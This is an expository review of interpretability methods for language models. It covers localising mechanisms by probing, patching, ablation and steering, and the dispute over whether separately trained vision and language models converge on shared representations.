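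But a transfer only tests whether the receiving model uses the concept. Network C still detects long sentences perfectly when given B's activations, although B itself never uses sentence length. To show that both models use a concept, the researcher also has to change the concept in the donor model and check that the donor's answers change accordingly. Transfers should also work in the opposite direction. Even then, the models may process the concept differently after the patched layer, since many computations can lead from "France" to "Paris".

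## Testing whether the peak layer is where the work is done

A successful patch shows that a model uses a representation, but not which layer produced it. A patch at layer 14 may work because layer 6 wrote the information and no later layer has read it yet. To show that a mechanism is localised, meaning that identifiable components at a particular depth do most of the computation, a researcher has to separate four depths:

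1. where a component writes the information into the residual stream
2. where a probe or similarity score picks it up most easily
3. where changing it alters the output most
4. where later components read it

A similarity peak is evidence only about the second.

### A network whose peak layer does nothing useful

Suppose a six-layer network receives sentences such as "In the river stood a jaguar" and "In the garage stood a Jaguar", each followed by a question about whether the thing is alive. Layer 2 uses "river" or "garage" to write a value s into the residual stream at "jaguar", with s = 1 for the animal and −1 for the car. Layer 5 reads s from there and writes the answer into the residual stream at the last token.

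The stream at "jaguar" has two coordinates, (s + z, z), where z is unrelated variation between sentences. After layers 1 and 2, z follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 2. Layers 3 and 4 each halve z, and layers 5 and 6 each double it. Layer 5 also subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so it recovers s exactly, however large z is.

The table compares several tests:

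- CKA is measured against a second network with the same s and an unrelated z. It equals 1/(1 + 2σ² + 4σ⁴) once s is present.
- The probe uses the difference between the two groups' averages, so it reads only the first coordinate.
- The patch replaces the stream at "jaguar" with the stream from a sentence with the opposite meaning.
- The push adds half the stream's typical length to the first coordinate, to turn a car into an animal.

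| Layer | What it does | CKA after it | Probe accuracy after it | Answer if skipped | Patch after it | Push after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing relevant | 0 | 50% | correct | no effect | flips answer |
| 2 | writes s | 0.01 | 69% | lost | flips answer | flips answer |
| 3 | halves z | 0.14 | 84% | correct | flips answer | no effect |
| 4 | halves z | 0.57 | 98% | correct | flips answer | no effect |
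| 5 | reads s, writes the answer | 0.14 | 84% | lost | no effect | no effect |
| 6 | doubles z | 0.01 | 69% | correct | no effect | no effect |

CKA and probe accuracy both peak at layer 4, but skipping that layer changes no answers. A logistic-regression probe could learn to subtract the second coordinate and would be perfect from layer 2 onwards. Its accuracy would then plateau, as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), where probe performance varied little from three-eighths of the network's depth onwards.

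Patches work equally well after layers 2, 3 and 4, which shows that the network writes s no later than layer 2 and reads it no earlier than layer 5. The push gives a different result because its size depends on the length of the stream, which is greater when z is large. It even works after layer 1, before the network has written s, because the push stays in the stream until layer 5 reads it.

### What each intervention can locate

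Ablation can remove either a component or a direction. Replacing a layer's output with its average tests whether that layer contributes, and in the example it would identify layers 2 and 5. Removing a concept's direction v from the stream,

$$h \leftarrow h-(h\cdot v)\,v,$$

tests whether later layers still need that information. It can work at any depth between the writer and the last reader, unless a later layer writes the information again.

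Patching a whole activation has the same limitation. Patching only what one layer adds to the stream is more specific, because it leaves out what came from earlier layers. Steering adds a vector to the stream, as the push did, to test whether a change in one direction is enough to alter the model's output. Its effect depends on the vector's size and on how many layers come afterward.

All three tests need comparisons with other layers at a similar depth. An ablation near the end of a model may look more effective than an earlier one only because few layers remain to restore what it removed.

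Steering and ablation experiments also need comparisons with other directions. For steering, a random vector of equal length is a reasonable control. For ablation, a random direction is a very lenient control, because in d dimensions it contains on average only 1/d of an activation's squared length. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between sentences with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The ratio between these two figures grows with the model's width, so it is not a useful measure of the effect's size. A stricter control removes other directions that contain as much of the activation's squared length as the concept's direction does.

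Finally, the researcher should measure unrelated behaviour. An intervention that impairs everything may have damaged the model without removing a particular concept.

*What's in a Name?* (2026) studied how parts of a drug's name influence a language model's answers about the drug, with controls for both layer and direction. Steering along a learned direction at layer 8 flipped 84% of one group of answers and, with the sign reversed, 76% of another. A random direction at layer 8 and a learned direction from layer 23 had almost no effect. Layer 10 gave similar results to layer 8, so the evidence points to a region of the model more than to a single layer.

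### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Research on factual knowledge found an early mismatch between where information is located in a model and where intervening controls the output. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researcher adds noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. If the answer returns, those activations carry the fact. Meng and colleagues used such results to choose which layers' weights their editing method, ROME, changes to replace one fact with another.

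*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing with editing on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open 28-layer language model. They edited each fact at several layers and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the new, false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

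The 94.7% may mostly reflect failure at one layer, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But this ceiling can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact, and the choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, and it added most when the edit forced the model to give the true answer to the same noisy prompt used in tracing.

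Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing tests where activations carry a fact, while editing tests where a change to the weights can override it. In the six-layer network, a new component at layer 3 or 4 could overwrite s even though layer 2 wrote it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, and a mismatch between the tracing and editing results doesn't show that the tracing was wrong.

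### Readable layers and steerable layers

Later work found similar mismatches between probing and steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in three models that process text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognise the emotion at each layer. They then pushed the stream towards an emotion at one layer at a time and measured the emotion of the resulting text. They number layers from 0.

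| Model | Layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at layer 27 did no better than steering in a random direction, so choosing the layer by probe accuracy would have worked badly. Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle-to-late layers was 26 times as effective, but that compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as steering at layer 27, and even that ratio means little because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero.

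Wang and colleagues also argue that the best steering depth is similar across architectures, because it always fell between 48% and 74% of the way through the model. But three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about 17% of the time. In MiniCPM-o, even steering towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect, so its steering peak may be the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

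The layer where a probe works best is sometimes close to the layer where steering works best. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probing and steering in speech models. For speaker sex in Whisper, a speech recogniser, probing peaked at layer index 9 and steering at 23, and the two curves were almost uncorrelated. For speaker age in HuBERT, another speech model, the peaks were at 13 and 12, and the correlation was 0.64. Probe accuracy may therefore suggest where to try steering first, but each model needs its own test.

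There may also be no single best layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of steering was spread over neighbouring layers, so it steered a block of five.

#### Syntax: a null push and a late patch

The person leaving is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested this distinction with 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German. Probes often identified the right person from a model's activations even when the model answered incorrectly.

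The researchers first tried to correct Qwen3-0.6B Instruct by steering it along the probe's direction at the probe's best layer. Steering at any strength changed none of its 18 wrong answers to "promise" questions and none of its 14 correct answers to "tell" questions.

They then patched activations from other "donor" sentences into four models, one layer at a time. The last column shows how much more often patches from the right kind of donor sentence corrected a wrong answer on the "promise" questions than patches from the wrong kind did.

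| Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for patching | Advantage of the right donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

Lu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, moves the usable form of the information about ten layers later. Only the two Qwen3-0.6B models allow a comparison of the same model before and after this training. Between them, the best patching layer moved six to eight layers later, and the probe's peak moved two layers earlier, which accounts for the rest of the gap. The search for the best patching layer also started at each model's best probing layer, so it could not have found an earlier peak. In the 14B model, the advantage was already between 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22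 to layer 27, which looks more like a plateau than a peak.

The failed push is also less informative than it seems. When the researchers tested probes on verbs missing from the training sentences, only the 14B model's probe still worked well on "promise" sentences. The 0.6B probe's direction may partly have marked the verb instead of the person leaving. If so, we would expect pushing along it to have little effect on the answer at any layer.

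#### A favoured layer and its neighbours

Henry's study shows how much a conclusion can depend on the control. Henry followed 17 concepts through 29 language models and estimated a direction for each concept at every layer. Each direction rotated substantially over the layers where its concept's separation peaked. Henry proposed that the best place to extract a concept is the "handoff layer", just after this rotation ends.

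The test removed the concept's direction at the handoff layer and measured how much separation remained at the end of the model. In 69% of 493 combinations of model and concept, this left less separation than removing the direction at the peak. In an early comparison with layers at similar depth, removal at the handoff layer left less separation 94.5% of the time. However, in that comparison Henry removed the direction at all of a concept's handoff layers, an average of 2.57, but at only one control layer. The handoff layers also extended deeper into the model than the control layer.

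Handoff layers did better than their controls, one layer of similar depth for each, in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is consistent with chance. Henry withdrew the original claim and now attributes the advantage over the peak mainly to depth. The study measured separation at the final layer, so it doesn't show which layers affect a model's answers.

#### Two tasks, two depths

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined whether language models can report changes to their own activations. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The model detected the injection most often when they added the vector in the middle layers, but it identified the concept more often when they added the vector in later layers. Correct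 identification is less surprising in the late layers, because a "bread" vector near the output can directly raise the probability of the word "bread".

These curves show where adding the vector worked best, not which layers detected it. To find those layers, the researchers removed components after the injection. Removing whole attention layers had little effect, and none of the 50 attention heads they examined closely was critical. Each layer also has an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, and the one at layer 45 gave the clearest result. Replacing its output with the average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2% when the vector was added at layer 37.

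The layer 45 MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when the researchers patched it into a run without an injection. When they added the vector at layer 29, removing this MLP again had the largest effect of any component. This is good evidence that it contributes to detection, eight layers after the most effective place to add the vector. But the remaining 24.2% means other components must contribute too.

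### How interventions can mislead

A component can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose two components can each write the correct answer, but the second does so only when the first fails. Removing either one has no effect because the other still writes the answer. Only removing both eliminates it. This is one possible reason ablating attention had so little effect on detection in Gemma.

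Later layers may also undo a push. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at layer 9, where its probes were close to their best for every topic. Probes detected the push at that layer, but it faded within a few layers and did not change the model's behaviour. Pushing over a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. The researchers attribute the fading to self-repair, although an ordinary increase in the residual stream's norm would also dilute a fixed push.

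Interventions can also produce activations that the model would never produce on its own. When Lu and colleagues used their strongest interventions, the scores moved towards whichever answer position the model favoured under heavy disturbance, regardless of the question.

Ablation can do the same if the concept's direction overlaps with the shared offset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found such an overlap in BAGEL, a model that understands and generates images. At six late layers, the direction they ablated accounted for 47% to 58% of the activations' squared length before centring, and 0.4% to 3.2% after. Halving the activations' component along that direction lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 53.6 percentage points. Setting the component to its average value would have been a gentler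 test, because it removes the variation but keeps the offset.

#### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching a single direction can change the output even if the model never uses the information in question. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for everything else, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on ordinary inputs, but a positive value would, through a later layer, make the model answer "animal".

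A researcher wants to turn a car, at (−1, 0), into an animal, at (1, 0), by patching along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch changes the car's component along v to match the animal's:

$$(-1,0)+\sqrt{2}\,v=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the model answers "animal". The patch produced this answer by combining an unused signal with a normally inactive pathway, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that they have found the direction the model uses.

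Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, so it is a warning sign when patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Researchers should also check whether the part of the direction that affects the output varies with the concept on ordinary inputs. The risk is greatest when they search for the direction that changes the output most, because that search can pick out dormant pathways as well as real ones.

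### When localisation succeeds

Zhang and colleagues give a well-supported example in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. They calculated the direction from the average embedding (starting vector) of image tokens to that of text tokens, and removed it while the model answered text-only questions. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a spatial navigation task by 27.6 percentage points. Accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the removal did not simply damage the model.

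Their controls address most of the rival explanations above:

- None of 101 random directions had as large a selective effect.
- Directions that removed as much of the activation had almost no selective effect when ablated over layers 0 to 7, whereas the original direction still had a clear one.
- Removing the original direction at layer 20 changed accuracy on the spatial task by only 0.8 points.
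- Adding the direction back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of the lost points.
- Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 2.0 points.

These results show that Chameleon's spatial answers depend on this direction in its early layers. They don't show that layer 5 computes anything spatial, because the experiment removed a direction from the stream rather than a particular component's output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the components that write or read the signal.

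In this model, the probe for the direction also peaked at the layer where ablation had the most effect. But in BAGEL's pathway for understanding images, a probe along one direction was 73% accurate, and removing that direction had no selective effect on spatial questions. Probing alone therefore can't show whether the model uses the direction at the peak layer.

To show that a particular layer writes a concept, a researcher would need a more specific pattern of results:

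1. Patching the concept's position in the stream has little effect just before the layer and a large effect just after it.
2. Replacing the layer's output with its average impairs behaviour that depends on the concept, while doing the same to layers at similar depth does not.
3. Patching only that layer's output into a run without the concept makes the model behave as if the concept were present.
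4. Unrelated behaviour changes little, and the results hold on inputs that played no part in choosing the layer.

In the six-layer network, layer 2 passes all of these tests and layer 4 fails the first three. The layer 45 MLP in Gemma partly passes the second and third. If a researcher has only shown that patching the whole stream works after any layer from 10 to 18, they can conclude only that the information is in the stream by the end of layer 10 and that layers after 18 still use it. A similarity peak at layer 14 would not narrow that range.

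## Comparing separate models: the dispute over convergence

Researchers who ask whether separately trained models come to represent the world the same way have relied mainly on similarity scores and rarely used interventions like these. They have drawn conflicting conclusions from largely the same models and the same 1,024 captioned pictures.

### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks with different architectures, training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same events, so a model that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

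"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so training on more tasks leaves models fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the range of representations they are likely to learn.

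In an idealised world, they can prove it. Suppose every event has exactly one image and one description, and a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, the dot product of two activations becomes

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If dogs and leads often occur together, then so do their images, and so do their descriptions. An image model and a text model therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Centring removes the constant, so their CKA would be 1.

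In real data, events and observations don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a belief in free speech is hard to put into a picture, and that a description may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse. They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share may limit how similar the models trained on them can become.

More data doesn't guarantee convergence either. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any sample size met the researchers' standards for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, made agreement reliable from 4,096 examples upwards. This result supports the argument from simplicity more than the argument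 from data, and fits Braun and colleagues' finding that economical networks tend to have similar geometry.

For their main experiment, Huh and colleagues ran pictures from Wikipedia through vision models and the captions through language models. They computed mKNN with ten neighbours for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

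### Does the trend survive calibration?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs, and used their shuffling method to calibrate the highest score for each pair. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mKNN it stayed near 0.85.

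They therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. A version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the distances between neighbours aren't converging either. Gröger and colleagues see their hypothesis as a refinement of the original. Two models with identical geometry must have identical neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

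A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself could have removed the rest. Because CKA's chance level varies between layers, the maximum over layer pairs in each shuffle tends to come from the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score.

Suppose a small language model's best layer scores 0.40 against a vision model, and the highest chance level among its layers is 0.20. The calibrated score is about 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A larger model's best layer scores 0.45, but the highest chance level among its layers is 0.30, in a different layer. Its calibrated score is about 0.15/0.70, or 0.21, so the larger model now scores lower than the small one. If each model's best layer had a chance level of 0.10, correcting for that level instead would give 0.33 for the small model and 0.39 for the larger one.

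Shi and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. The table gives the rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA score, averaged over vision models:

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster, and the trend remained. When the researchers used a fixed middle or final layer, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Calibration barely changed the trends for mKNN, which has the same chance level at every layer.

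Some results went against their predictions. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88, so the order of the two steps can't be the whole explanation. They also expected calibration to weaken the trend in Pythia by a specified amount, but the trend did not weaken that much. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons used only three model sizes each, so a perfect ordering would arise by chance one time in six.

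Preprocessing may matter more than any of this. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before comparing models. After Shi and colleagues subtracted the average shuffled score, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without clipping. A few dominant dimensions could explain the difference, since clipping would limit their influence. The neighbour trend is robust to calibration but, at least in this family, not to preprocessing, while the global trend is uncertain on both counts.

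### How fine is the agreement?

A trend can be strong while the scores remain low. The main comparison in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) was between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. On the Wikipedia pictures, the two models had an mKNN of 0.135, meaning they shared an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten.

Koepke and colleagues then searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With only 1,024 pictures, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because the collection contains few other cars. With millions, its nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same make. In a collection of 15 million, the overlap fell to 0.008.

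Shi and colleagues did a similar test with nested sets of pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The table shows both studies' results for vision–language pairs with ten neighbours:

| Collection | Inputs | Overlap | Chance level | Overlap relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 times |
| Web images (LAION) | 15 million | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 12,000 times |
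| COCO | 256 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 2.3 times |
| COCO | 16,384 | 0.0085 | 0.0006 | 14 times |

As the collections grow, the overlap falls but its ratio to chance rises, so reporting only one of the two would be misleading. (Koepke and colleagues give the ratio for 15 million inputs as about 800, but that would fit a collection of one million.)

Suppose two models agree on 14 equally common topics but choose neighbours at random within each topic. With 1,024 inputs, each topic has about 73, so each model picks 10 neighbours from the other 72 inputs in the topic. The expected overlap is 10/72, or 0.14, which is about what DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA scored. If the number of neighbours is always 1% of the inputs, the expected overlap stays at 0.14 for a collection of any size. Koepke and colleagues found the same stability in real models and concluded that the original experiment had measured only coarse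 agreement.

But agreeing on 14 topics would give an overlap of only about 0.00001 with 15 million inputs and ten neighbours. The models would have to agree on about 12,000 topics to reach 0.008, which suggests that they also share some finer structure. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues display from the larger collections were near-duplicates their filter missed.

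#### Is the fall an artefact?

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to scale. If the number of neighbours stays at ten, an input's tenth neighbour is usually closer in a larger collection, so the score measures agreement over shorter distances. In their COCO tests, scores with 10 and 100 neighbours differed by at most 4% when the neighbours made up the same share of the inputs.

This explains why the scores fell, but the fall still reflects how image and text models differ. The same change of scale had almost no effect on pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, and a modest effect on pairs of vision models. Koepke and colleagues likewise found overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 between models of the same modality in the larger collections. If image and text models agreed equally well at all distances, their scores would not have fallen so far. Both groups' measurements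 therefore support the conclusion that image and text models agree less on close neighbours than on distant ones.

The link between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models also depends on scale. Koepke and colleagues found that with a million Wikipedia inputs, stronger language models were no longer more similar to DINOv2 when the measure compared each input's ten nearest neighbours, but they were when it compared the nearest 1% of inputs. Even with 1,024 inputs, newer language models were less similar to DINOv2 than the original trend predicted when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The old trend line predicted their similarity scores less accurately than their average score did. The trend partly continued on two capability measures closer to ordinary text prediction. The analysis kept the vision models fixed, so it can't show what would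 happen if both kinds of model improved together.

#### Longer captions

If captions leave out too much, fuller ones should raise similarity, and Huh and colleagues found that they did. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and found that the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, vision–language pairs reached 83–92% of the similarity between vision models on CKA, but only 51–58% on RSA, which gives more weight to the full ordering of distances.

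They interpret this as agreement on categories and disagreement about the details within them. Their other figures fit this less well. When they compared only images of the same class, the RSA scores were 77–85% of the level for vision models. When they compared class averages, the score was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to vision models, then, agreement was about as high within classes as between them. Nearly all pairs of ImageNet photographs come from different classes, so much of the shortfall must come from how individual photographs relate across classes, such as whether a particular dog is closer to a particular wolf or a particular sofa.

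### Trees and distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ both in scale and in whether the distances themselves count. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these differences using minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree joins all n inputs using n − 1 links with the shortest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. It does not compare the links' lengths, but each tree has to connect every region of the space.

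On the same 204 pairs studied by Gröger et al., tree overlap generally rose with model size, even after calibration. You et al. conclude that models converge on global as well as local relationships, and that the important division is between relationships and distances. But tree overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN, so it is unclear how much new information it adds.

Shi and colleagues point out that the tree must include every input's link to its nearest neighbour. Otherwise, replacing a longer link to that input with the missing one would shorten the tree. In their vision–language pairs, about 88% of the shared tree links were these nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links, which join separate clusters of neighbours, matched more often than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, but the evidence for a trend with model size was inconclusive.

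Nearest-neighbour links made up 88% of the matches, only slightly more than their 84–85% share of each tree. The other links made up about 15% of each tree and 12% of the matches, so they matched roughly three-quarters as often as nearest-neighbour links. The models therefore do seem to share some larger-scale connections, but You and colleagues haven't established that these connections become more similar as models grow.

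To test distances, You and colleagues reduced the credit for each shared neighbour or link according to how much its length differed between the models:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln d_X-\ln d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the two lengths after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. For neighbours, the score kept 85.6% of its original value at τ = 1, 39.2% at τ = 0.1 and 5.8% at τ = 0.01. A stricter test has to lower the score, and at τ = 0.01 even a 5% difference in length removes over 99% of the credit. A typical difference of 17% would produce roughly the loss seen at τ = 1, so the models' distances were not wildly different. The trend with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is better evidence than the drop in score.

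#### Same order, different distances?

Shi and colleagues tried to fit all these results into one ordering of criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. Exact agreement on all distances is the strongest, followed by agreement on the order of all distances. Agreement on neighbours and agreement on spanning trees are weaker still, and are on separate branches of the ordering. Huh and colleagues predict exact agreement on theoretical grounds, but their experiment tested a criterion near the bottom of the ordering.

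One way to reconcile the results, given this ordering, is that two models might agree on the order of all distances but stretch them differently. That would leave neighbours and trees intact but lower CKA. Shi and colleagues proved that two particular contrastive objectives, which train a model to tell related inputs from unrelated ones, produce this pattern in a small theoretical model. In simulations, 94 of 96 pairs of runs agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs after about 17 billion examples, though the distances themselves still differed.

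Trained networks did not behave this way. When the researchers trained image networks with the two objectives, all 64 pairs failed the test of agreement even on neighbours. They also tried to predict one model's squared distances from the other's in 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models. Allowing any order-preserving curve instead of a straight line explained a median of only 0.04% to 0.12% more of the discrepancy. The models differ in which inputs they place closer together, so unequal stretching can't reconcile the results.

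The ordering of criteria is still useful because it keeps researchers from treating weak and strong forms of agreement as rival findings. But it strictly holds only when agreement is exact. As the earlier example of two tight clusters showed, models can have a CKA close to 1 and share very few neighbours.

### Matching individual features

Each of these scores combines many concepts. Researchers can instead break each model's activations into separate features and look for the same features in another model. Dravid and colleagues (2023), cited by Huh and colleagues, found "Rosetta neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. For language models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable property, such as being an adverb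 of frequency.

Before comparing dictionaries from two models, we need to know how well two dictionaries from the same model match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary.

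Many of the unmatched features had good explanations, so a feature can have a recognisable meaning without being reproducible. The amount of overlap also depended on the method. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and an older type of sparse autoencoder was more consistent between seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a match in about 75% of the others. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the dictionaries were smaller and the test used only writing directions.

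The average also combines many features that appeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that appeared in almost none. The stable features were more often about phrases or broader meanings, and the unstable ones about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features worsened the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how much less often they were active.

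The unstable features differed between runs but occupied similar regions of the activation space. Suppose one dictionary has three perpendicular features, and another has a feature midway between them. That feature has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three, so it matches none of them, even though it lies in the space they span. A missing match may therefore mean only that the two dictionaries divided the same space differently.

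This makes low match rates between models hard to interpret. If 30% of features in one model had counterparts in another, that would be poor agreement if two dictionaries for the same model shared 90%, but impressive if they shared 35%. A study should therefore report the match rate between seeds within each model, using the same dictionary size and matching rule. Cosine similarity between directions in two separate models means little without a fitted map, so the study needs another way to find matches. One option is to compare when the features are active on the same text, with shuffled text as a control. Even a good match could reflect a shared word instead of a shared meaning.

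### What convergence would mean for one concept

Suppose the concept is "is an animal" and mKNN rises from 0.10 to 0.16 as language models improve. The average number of shared neighbours has then risen from 1 to 1.6 out of ten. That gain might come from animals, but it could equally come from sport, buildings or the names in the captions. Even the smallest model may already separate animals from everything else perfectly, in which case the trend has nothing to do with this concept.

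A low score is also poor evidence that models don't share a concept, since both models in the two-cluster example encoded "is an animal" perfectly. The results of Koepke and colleagues therefore count against a single shared geometry, but the models may still share many concepts. For finer concepts, such as a breed of dog, agreement on close neighbours matters more, so its fall in larger collections is a reason to doubt that the models share them.

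If the Aristotelian hypothesis is right, it gives some support for shared geometry at short range, but none for shared coordinates or shared use. Tree overlap adds evidence that some links between groups of inputs also match. A feature that reappears across models would be more specific evidence than either, because a researcher can check what activates it. Unlike the patches between the English and German models, none of these findings tests shared use.

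*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure is not enough to determine what a model represents, and relates this to the disjunction problem. If a state responds to both animals and toy animals, it could represent "animal" and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "animal or toy animal" and always be right. Two models that make the same mistakes would have the same structure under either reading. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to account for how models use their representations in a task. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds that even those who accept convergence do not agree on what the models are converging to.

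A more direct test would train a probe for one concept, such as animals, on one model and apply it to another, using a rotation fitted on unrelated pictures and captions. The test set should include toy animals, and captions that mention animals missing from the picture. If the probe still worked on models too weak to score well on mKNN, the concept would have been shared before the disputed general convergence.

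## A worked case: the middle-layer peak in multilingual models

Many researchers think multilingual language models have a language-neutral concept space in their middle layers. On this view, the early layers turn words of any language into concepts, the middle layers work on those concepts, and the last layers turn the result back into words. Much of the evidence comes from similarity profiles, so the claim is a good test of the checks described so far.

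### The case for a concept space

Wu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the last-token activations of 5,260 English sentences and those of their professional Chinese translations. They tested Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. In these models, including BLOOM, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, and the margin was largest in the middle layers.

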